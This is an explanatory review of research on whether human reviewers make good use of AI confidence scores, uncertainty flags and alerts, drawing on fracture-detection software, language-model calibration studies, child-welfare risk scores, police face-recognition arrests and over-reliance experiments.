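# Do human reviewers use the confidence signals AI systems show them?

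## Confidence signals, and what counts as using them

When an AI system reads an X-ray, estimates a risk or drafts a document, a human reviewer often has to accept, change or reject the result. Many systems show the reviewer how far to trust each output with a confidence signal, such as a percentage, an "unsure" mark or a warning. These signals help only if they improve the reviewer's decisions, and researchers in medicine, computing and public administration have tried to find out how often they do.

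The University Children's Hospital Zurich has used BoneView, a program that checks X-rays for broken bones, since 2023. BoneView marks nothing when its confidence is below 50%, draws a solid box around the suspected fracture when it is above 90%, and draws a dashed box and reports "doubt" when it is in between. *Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software* describes "doubt" as an uncertain finding that needs additional review. A doctor who sees a dashed box therefore has to decide what to make of it.

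Altmann-Schneider, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, ran the program on 1,198 elbow X-rays from the hospital and compared its output with the readings of paediatric radiologists. Of the 157 "doubt" findings, which the program marks with dashed boxes, 44 were real fractures that the solid boxes missed and 113 were false alarms. If the doctor treats every dashed box as a fracture, the program finds 90.7% of the fractures and raises a false alarm on about 20% of the cases without one. If the doctor ignores every dashed box, those figures fall to 83.9% and about 4%. Either rule produces many errors. The dashed box is useful if the doctor looks again and can tell the fractures from the false alarms, but the study tested the software alone, so it cannot show whether doctors do this successfully.

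### Three kinds of signal

A confidence score is a number or label showing how likely an output is to be right. An uncertainty flag marks an output for a closer look, often because its score falls in a set range, as with BoneView's dashed box. The flag carries less information than the score, since findings at 51% and 89% look the same on the screen. A monitor alert is a warning that something may be wrong, sent by separate software that watches a system or a person's orders.

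Confidence scores have several origins. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, computes a probability for each category, and the highest one can serve as its confidence. That number can depend heavily on where in the output the developer reads it. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy varied little across the set-ups, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But when Yorke applied the same rule to all eight, sending any answer with a score below 0.99 to a person, the rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another. In the set-up with the fewest flags, the model wrote out its reasoning first, and the procedure may have read the probability at a point before the final answer.

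Another method is to run the model several times on the same question and count how often the answers agree. Agreement can mislead when the runs share a mistake. Yorke's experiment compared different set-ups as well as plain repeats. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. The coders may be wrong about some of these, but the eight answers came from one model, so they are clearly not independent.

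A developer can also ask a language model to state its confidence, in words or as a percentage, next to its answer. This takes only one run and doesn't require access to the model's internals, which companies often keep private.

Monitor alerts are different because the monitoring software has its own error rate. Reviewers therefore need to know the alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Alerts also differ in how hard they are to ignore. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a study of computer security warnings, places them on a scale from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, where the user must respond before continuing. Firefox, for example, refused to load a suspected fraudulent page until the user clicked a link to proceed anyway.

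### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of right answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the standard definition, which in simple notation is

P(correct | confidence c) = c

for every value c that the system produces. Of all the outputs with a score of 80%, 80% should be right. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its outputs into bins by score, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, and zero is perfect.

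Calibration is always relative to a particular set of cases. BoneView labels a finding "doubt" when its confidence is between 50% and 90%. In Zurich, 40 of 66 lower-leg findings with this label were real fractures (61%), compared with 47 of 106 forearm findings (44%) and 44 of 157 elbow findings (28%). A doctor who reads the label as "more likely than not" would therefore be wrong about forearms and elbows. The manufacturer chose the thresholds to balance missed fractures against false alarms, and a confidence value used that way need not match the frequency of real fractures, but a doctor can't tell this from the dashed box that marks a "doubt" finding.

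Even a perfectly calibrated score may not help reviewers find errors. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 outputs right and shows "80%" beside every one. Its calibration error is zero, but right and wrong outputs have the same score, so a reviewer with time to check 25 might as well pick at random, and will find five errors on average. Now suppose another system also gets 80 of 100 right, but shows "96%" on 75 outputs, of which 72 are right, and "32%" on the other 25, of which 8 are right. This system is also perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer who checks its 25 low-scoring outputs can catch 17 of the 20 errors.

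The two systems differ in discrimination, the tendency of correct outputs to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first system gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the second gets 0.875.

Some real models come close to always printing the same number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models, when asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Wang and colleagues found that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They then trained one of the models with a reward for calibration. Its calibration error fell, but its discrimination did not improve,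 because the training mostly shifted its stated confidence among a few high values. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Larger models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models that were at or near the frontier in early 2026. It scored their stated confidence by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time gets 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103. Its confidence ranged over the whole scale and was clearly higher when its answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview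 was the most accurate model, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy learns little about the quality of the confidence score.

How well a confidence score is calibrated also depends on where it comes from. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined four models and found that their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities and then corrected. A product that shows a model's stated confidence may therefore be using the less well calibrated of two available signals.

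### From the screen to the decision

Even if the score is good, the reviewer still has to see it, understand it, weigh it against everything else they know, and act. Cranor described a similar sequence of steps for security warnings, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe one for human oversight of AI in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

A reviewer can fail at any step between noticing a confidence signal and acting on it. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people visiting secure websites never looked for the browser's lock icon, though it was on the screen the whole time. A reviewer can see a dashed box but misunderstand how often it is right, or understand it and still give it too much or too little weight. The last step, acting, depends on the organisation as much as on the person. Gaube and colleagues list authority, skill, time and cost among the factors that determine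 whether a reviewer can step in, and they warn of an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

Reviewers can misjudge how much weight to give the AI in two ways. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, in cases the reviewer would have got right alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A doctor may distrust a program but accept its output anyway to save time.

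To observe over-reliance in this strict sense, a researcher has to know what the reviewer would have decided alone. Many experiments therefore ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and ask again. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, did this with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, labeling each piece of advice as high, medium or low confidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where only one of the two, reviewer or AI, starts out right. When the reviewer starts out right and the AI is wrong, the reviewer either keeps the right answer or over-relies by giving it up. When the reviewer starts out wrong and the AI is right, the reviewer either switches to the right answer or under-relies by not switching. The share who keep the right answer in the first situation and the share who switch in the second are separate measures.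 A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly, which requires a good score on both measures.

In ordinary work the reviewer usually sees the AI's output straight away, and nobody records an independent first answer. This makes over-reliance much harder to detect in a hospital or an office than in a laboratory.

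### A test of use

A reviewer uses a confidence signal if a different signal would have changed their decision and the signal improves that decision. Someone who rejects every output scored below 90% meets the first condition, but fails the second if the score does not separate right outputs from wrong ones. Someone who ignores the score and studies each case carefully may decide well, but they are not using the signal, and the organisation could switch it off without any loss.

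A clean test would show different reviewers the same output with different scores, assigned at random. This is rarely acceptable outside the laboratory, but a software fault once created similar conditions. In Allegheny County in the United States, call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For more than a year, a fault corrupted part of the program's input data and made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been.

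Workers did not simply follow the screen, since calls with the same displayed score went to investigation at different rates. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% to investigation when the true score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations look justified, since social workers opened a case after more than half of them, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range. Workers corrected less for scores that were too high, and did so only at the top of the scale.

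So these workers avoided a good deal of over-reliance, but it is harder to say whether they used the score. After the program arrived, the overall share of calls sent to investigation stayed at about 45%, but the share for the riskiest group rose from 58% to 71%, which suggests that the score did influence decisions. Yet within that group the rate was about the same whatever score the screen displayed, even where one component of the score was more than 12 points too low, so the displayed number seems to have made little difference for those calls. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could see the family's records for themselves and had learned the job without a score. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the data can't show whether workers used the score because nobody assigned the errors at random.

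### What an approval rate hides

Organisations often check whether review works by looking at the share of actions reviewers approve. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, proposes 1,000 actions, of which 970 are fine and 30 are mistakes. Three reviewers each approve 97% of the 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Right outputs approved (of 970) | Wrong outputs approved (of 30) | Approval rate |
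|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the mistakes | 970 | 0 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 941 | 29 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 right outputs and no mistakes | 940 | 30 | 97% |

If 97% of outputs are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so might a reviewer who never reads anything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction between the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from being unable to tell when to follow it.

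The same reasoning applies to any remedy that is supposed to make reviewers pay attention, whether it is a box to tick, a signature or a checklist. Three measures are needed to judge one:

1. How often reviewers complete the step.
2. Whether their decisions change.
3. Whether decisions change more where the AI is wrong than where it is right.

A step that reviewers almost always complete, but that doesn't affect their decisions, is a compliance ritual. It produces a record of review without changing which outputs go through. A step that does change decisions can still be useless or harmful, so the third measure is also needed.

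In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, reviewers might at first reject 3 of the 30 mistakes and 10 of the 970 right outputs. A remedy that makes them more suspicious of everything might raise both rejection rates by ten percentage points, so that they stop 3 more mistakes but also reject 97 more right outputs. A remedy that helps them see what is wrong might instead lead them to reject 15 mistakes and 30 right outputs. This raises the rejection rate by 40 points for mistakes and by about 2 points for right outputs, which clearly passes the third measure. But because mistakes are rare, reviewers stop 12 more mistakes while rejecting 20 more right outputs. That is worthwhile if a missed mistake does much more harm than a wrongly rejected output, as it would with a child's broken elbow, but not if the two do about the same harm.

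Completion is the easiest of the three to measure, since software records every click. To find out whether decisions changed, an organisation has to compare these reviewers with others who did not have the extra step. The third measure also requires someone to establish which outputs were wrong, because an approval log does not contain that information.

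## Whether reviewers look at a confidence signal and understand it

A click in a review log shows that someone completed a step, but not whether they looked at the confidence signal first. Researchers can check this by tracking reviewers' eye movements, or by hiding the signal behind a button and counting how often reviewers open it. Few studies seem to do this, and much of the evidence on attention is indirect.

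Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave eye-tracking glasses to 16 hospital staff, who tried out a program that forecasts staffing needs and suggests changes to the shift plan. The gaze results cover only the page of suggestions, so they don't show whether staff looked at the uncertainty display that came with the forecasts. When the program gave a short reason under each suggestion, staff spent 24% of their viewing time on the suggestions, compared with 19% without the reasons, and 65% on the shift plan itself, compared with 73%. They accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, and three of them missed the reasons entirely.

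Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that staff read the reasons instead of checking the plan, though part of the change may come from the time it takes to read more text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports something similar from a large experiment on decisions made with a language model. People who saw uncertainty marks on the relations within an answer clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI. So a reviewer can pay attention to the signal and end up with less evidence of their own.

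Changes in behaviour are weaker evidence. In breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that people agreed less with the AI and took longer when its confidence was low. They had probably noticed the score, although the extra time could also mean the low-scoring cases were harder. If behaviour doesn't change, it is even harder to tell what happened, because the reviewer may have missed the score, misread it or decided that it didn't matter.

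### Face recognition: a lead treated as a match

Police use of face recognition shows how little a written warning can achieve. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns a list of similar faces from a database, often with a similarity score for each. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* describes the usual safeguard. Departments and software companies warn officers that a result is only a lead and that they need other evidence before an arrest.

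The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records. Fifteen had arrested people the software had picked out, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. In one report, police called such a result a "100% match". An officer in Reno used the same phrase to a man he was wrongly arresting, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino Arrest*.

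The policy in St. Louis describes face-recognition results as "nonscientific" and tells officers not to base a decision on them alone. A detective there uploaded a blurry image of a man whose face was partly behind a surgical mask, and one of the results was Christopher Gatlin. The only other evidence was the word of a victim with a brain injury, whom officers steered towards Gatlin's photograph. The detective arrested Gatlin anyway, and Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. When a lawyer later asked the detective in court whether this was a reliable way to identify someone, he said it was not.

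The Post's figures don't give a rate of misuse, because the 23 departments were not a random sample and nobody counted the matches that officers checked and dropped. It is also unclear how many officers had the warnings in mind, because the ones the Post quotes come from policies and manuals, which an officer may have read months earlier or not at all. The ACLU concludes that the warnings don't work but says it does not know why.

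A pending lawsuit in Florida describes how a caution about a match can fail to reach the investigating officer. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a sheriff's sergeant ran a facial recognition search for another police department and emailed the investigating officer that the photos showed a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. The email allegedly contained no reminder that this was only a lead, and no scores for other candidates. The officer copied the 93% into his application for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, although a restaurant manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that the charges have since been dropped.

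These are one side's allegations. If they are true, the officer and the judge saw a number that someone else had chosen to pass on, and neither ever saw the software's screen. The complaint also describes a 2015 case from the same area in which the software's confidence was low, but an analyst sent officers the man's photograph as the likely culprit.

Many officers do take a further step, but it often repeats the error. They put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and ask a witness to choose. The software picked that face because it resembles the culprit, so the witness is likely to pick it too. According to the complaint, a witness had chosen the software's false match in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States. Police also often skipped checks that don't depend on the face. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence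 of racial bias* (2025), summarising the Post's findings, reports that police failed to check alibis in six of the eight wrongful arrests known at the time.

Courts may give the warning more force than a policy manual does. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit against a Florence detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The detective denies wrongdoing. The Post had already found four arrests in Florence without independent evidence. Department policy treats matches only as leads, according to the suit described in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

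### What the number is about

In face recognition, a similarity score measures how close two images are after the software has turned each face into numbers, but someone who reads "93% match" will probably think there is a 93% chance that the police have the right person. Suppose police run 100 searches in which the best candidate scores 93%, and in 60 of them the culprit's photograph isn't in the database. At least 60 of the 100 candidates are then innocent, despite scoring 93%. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks like them.

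Medical programs invite a different mistake, which is to take the probability of a disease for confidence in the diagnosis. If a program has to choose between "cancer" and "benign" and gives cancer a probability p, its confidence in its answer is

confidence = max(p, 1 − p)

So when p is 6%, the program answers "benign" with 94% confidence. Its confidence is lowest when p is 50%. For benign findings, a lower p means higher confidence, so a doctor who sees "benign, 6%" on the screen might mistake the 6% for low confidence.

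The hospital staff in the scheduling study made a similar error, confusing the size of a forecast with its certainty. The program drew its forecast as a line inside a shaded band, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. When asked for the days with the highest or lowest uncertainty, staff often chose the days when the band peaked or dipped instead of the days when it was widest or narrowest. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores for choosing wrong days or missing right ones. Staff scored at least 0.94 for finding the days that needed action, but only 0.28 to 0.50 on the questions about uncertainty.

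The mistakes continued even among people who had read the on-screen note explaining the band. Staff also felt less confident in their decisions with the band, rating their confidence 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.0 without it. The group was small, with sixteen people at one hospital, but most of them planned shifts for a living, so inexperience with the task doesn't explain the result.

Replacing the number with a word doesn't remove the problem. One reviewer may think of 70% as "high" confidence and another as "medium". If their hospital tells them to recheck every finding with medium confidence, they will recheck different cases. The developer can define what range each label covers, but then reviewers have to learn those ranges.

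### Percentages and frequencies

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested whether a different format helps, using a small image classifier far simpler than current models. Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer judged 15 photographs of moles, three of which were melanomas. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15, and the participants' first answers were right 53% of the time.

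Each participant saw one of four displays. One had no confidence score, one had the classifier's raw percentage, and one had a percentage that the researchers corrected to match the classifier's actual accuracy. The last put the corrected score in a sentence: in 100 samples like this, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. Since 51 out of 72 is 71%, the sentence contains about the same information as a score of 72%.

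Only participants who were shown frequencies responded to the confidence score. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. There was no such link for either kind of percentage, so correcting the percentage made no visible difference. Cao and colleagues point to earlier research in which people reasoned better with counts than with probabilities. The wording of the frequencies may also have helped, because it spells out what the number refers to and how many of the AI's answers would be wrong. Participants didn't feel they understood the frequencies any better than the percentages.

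The frequencies also limited false confidence. When a participant and the AI gave the same wrong answer, the participant's confidence rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale if they saw no score and by 10 points if they saw the raw percentage. It fell slightly if they saw frequencies.

But over-reliance did not fall. Among people whose first answer was right when the AI was wrong, 44% switched to the wrong answer when shown no score, 50% when shown the raw percentage, 61% when shown the corrected percentage and 57% when shown frequencies. Each figure is based on only 18 to 24 decisions, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

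Cao and colleagues suggest that beginners tend to trust the AI over themselves. Another possible explanation is that the AI was highly confident in most of the errors where participants could over-rely on it. It got three cases wrong, with raw confidence scores of 94%, 82% and 64%. The low score on the third could have served as a warning, but 88% of participants had already made the same mistake, so only six had a right answer to abandon. The other two cases account for 80 of the 86 chances to over-rely. Correction lowered the 94% score only to 85%, so even people who understood the score perfectly would have had good reason to follow the AI on that case.

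### Fluent answers, hedges and highlights

A language model's answer can sound confident whatever the score beside it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to that confidence, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

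The exact wording of a confidence signal seems to matter. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Hedging can improve accuracy this way only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

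Developers can also highlight the uncertain parts of an answer to show reviewers where to look. Results so far are mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that highlighting individual uncertain tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the AI more often overall but did not make them better at finding its errors. This may be because people assume the unhighlighted words are correct.

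A token's probability is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may give a word a low probability just because several other words would do equally well. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of highlighting computer code with thirty programmers. The programmers got no benefit from highlights on the tokens that the model had been least likely to produce. But they worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit.

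Reviewers also need to know what to do about a highlighted passage. In the hospital study, one shift planner asked what to do about the uncertainty band, and another said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026) describes a tool that ranks the uncertain passages in a long answer and gives the reader context and possible responses for each. In a test, 18 people checked answers more efficiently with the tool than with confidence cues alone, and found the work less demanding. The comparison doesn't show which of the tool's features made the difference.

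### Learning to correct a score

If a program's confidence scores are always too high, its users might learn to discount them. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched moving dots for a second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence scores and its accuracy differed between groups.

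| What the scores were like | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to use standard scores, but reversed scores were much harder to learn. By the later rounds, 44% of participants who saw reversed scores had not learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. This is a concern for displays that show the probability of disease next to a benign finding, because a lower number there means more confidence in the finding.

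Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, so a typical person took a score of 50% to mean about 65% and a score of 10% to mean about 29%.

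The starting values of w varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.8. For a person with average trust, a w one standard deviation below the mean turns a score of 70% into 42%, and one standard deviation above turns it into 94%. These are estimates from a fitted model, but they suggest that people can disagree as much about what a number means as about what a word means.

After each round, the person compares v with what happened and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference, so a confident mistake has a large effect. For example, a typical participant initially reads a score of 90% as 89%. If the AI turns out to be wrong, they would read the next 90% as about 76%, given a learning rate of 0.18 for both b and w (the middle of the range the researchers assumed beforehand).

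The experiment made learning unusually easy. Right and wrong answers had such different scores that a perfect observer could have used the scores to judge 97% of the answers correctly. Practice can teach people to treat a stated confidence of 90% as 70%, but it can't make up for a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well.

Reviewers also get much less feedback at work. A radiologist may learn months later whether a finding was right, or never. And if only 3% of outputs are wrong, as in the earlier example of an AI agent's 1,000 actions, 50 reviews contain one or two mistakes on average, compared with 25 in the experiment. To give reviewers similar practice, an organisation would have to collect past cases with known answers, include far more errors than usual, and tell reviewers the result after each case. It would also have to tell them how rare errors are in real work,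 or they might trust the system too little.

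## What changes when a confidence score is shown

A reviewer may notice a confidence score and read it correctly, yet make no better decisions because of it. Researchers can test whether the score helps by showing it to some people, hiding it from others and comparing their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, using a simple statistical model as the AI.

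In one experiment, 72 people guessed whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, each person judged 40 cases, giving an answer and then choosing whether to keep it or take the AI's. They gained 5 cents if the final answer was right and lost 2 cents if it was wrong. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, which gave the AI more hard cases than usual. The AI got 75% of the cases right, compared with 65% for the participants on their own.

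People who saw no score followed the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. People who saw one followed it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to follow it a little less when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same among participants who had to choose whether to follow the AI without seeing its answer. The score helped people decide when to trust the AI, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw no score.

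### Why better-placed trust may not help

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the AI. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When its confidence was low, people also did badly, and their answers were no better than the AI's.

Some arithmetic shows how small the effect can be. In a yes-or-no task, when a person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. Call the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer the switching rate. If people switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, then among cases with a given score

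change in accuracy = change in switching rate × (AI's accuracy − people's accuracy)

The AI in this experiment was 10 points more accurate than the participants, so even a 20-point rise in switching would add only 2 points to their accuracy. A difference that small is hard to detect with 36 people in each group. In the low-confidence cases the AI was still more accurate than the participants, but by a smaller margin, so trusting it less there did not improve people's accuracy and may have slightly reduced it.

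The result would be different if people did better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure. Suppose the AI gets 55% of those right and people get 75%. A score that lowers the switching rate by 20 points then adds 4 points to accuracy on those cases. Zhang and colleagues tried to give half their participants an advantage by showing them each person's marital status and withholding it from the AI. But withholding it only lowered the AI's accuracy on a test sample from 84% to 83%, so the participants' advantage was probably slight.

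### High, medium and low labels

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when a confidence label is misleading. They had 184 people solve logic puzzles before and after seeing an AI's advice. Each puzzle had five possible answers, and people working alone in a pilot had scored about 26%. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for 10 of the 20 puzzles.

The researchers call eight of the puzzles "calibrated" because the advice was either right and labeled high confidence or wrong and labeled low confidence. They call seven "miscalibrated" because the advice was either wrong and labeled high confidence or right and labeled low confidence. The other five were labeled medium confidence.

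Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. The score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.25 on the miscalibrated ones. This score is the share of cases in which the person did one of the following:

- gave the right final answer although the advice was wrong
- switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one
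- agreed with the AI from the start, and became more confident if both were right or less confident if both were wrong.

The labels strongly affected whether people followed the advice. When the advice was right, people who had started with a wrong answer switched more often than not if it had the high label, but most kept their wrong answer if it had the low label. People also rated advice with the high label as more useful, at 2.48 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.87 for the low label.

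The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but much weaker evidence that the labels help. Every piece of advice had a label, so the experiment did not compare showing confidence with hiding it. The calibrated puzzles were by construction those where following the label helps. Across all 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was a correct guide in only 8, little better than chance, so participants would have lost little by ignoring it.

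Fregosi and colleagues also use "calibrated" in an unusual way, applying it to single cases when it normally describes a whole set of outputs. Even a well-calibrated system produces some cases they would call miscalibrated, such as right answers with low scores. Their experiment shows how much worse people do on those cases, but not how much worse they do with a badly calibrated system.

All participants solved the puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and label on each one. The first three puzzles included no wrong or miscalibrated advice, because the researchers wanted to avoid early distrust. Some of the gap between 20 points and 2 may therefore come from the puzzles' difficulty or position in the sequence.

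### Scores that are ten points off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared whole systems instead of single cases. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People got about 65% right without help. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants judged ten photographs for practice, without learning the right answers, and then another 30.

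In a second experiment with the same number of people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answer after each practice photograph.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy | Advice adopted, people told | Gain in accuracy, people told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
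| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without the warning, people treated the scores as accurate. They accepted more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when the scores were too low. In both cases, they lost about five points of the gain from calibrated scores. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one noticed the problem.

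About three-quarters of participants noticed the miscalibration once the researchers had told them about it, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. People who knew the AI was overconfident accepted less of its advice, both right and wrong. They trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. They seem to have discounted the AI as a whole, when the sensible response to a score that is ten points too high is to subtract ten points.

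People in Li and Steyvers's experiment did learn to correct inflated scores, but they had 50 rounds of feedback, so ten practice photographs may be too few to learn this.

### Showing the score or hiding it

Li and colleagues always displayed a score, so their results can't show whether a calibrated score is better than none. Later experiments that compare the two, as Zhang and colleagues did, have had mixed results.

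Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to sort 192 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, answered again and then were shown the correct answer. Each participant worked with an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. About half saw the AI's confidence as shades of green, and the rest saw only its top answer.

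Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate AI and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. It had no clear effect with the one in between. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the most accurate AI and about 64% with the least accurate.

The least accurate AI also had the worst-calibrated scores, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the harm. The confidence display shaded several categories at once, so it also showed people the AI's runner-up answers, which the other group never saw. The analysis adjusts for how distorted each image was, but not for how good each person was at the task. With only 20 to 24 people in each condition, a few skilled or careless participants could account for some of the difference.

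Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, returned to the census task with 94 people and well-calibrated scores. They found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw the scores and people who didn't. People who saw the scores accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Because the AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases, a rise of one percentage point in the share of right answers rejected would offset a drop of three points in the share of wrong answers accepted. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result for hedged wording, which made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy.

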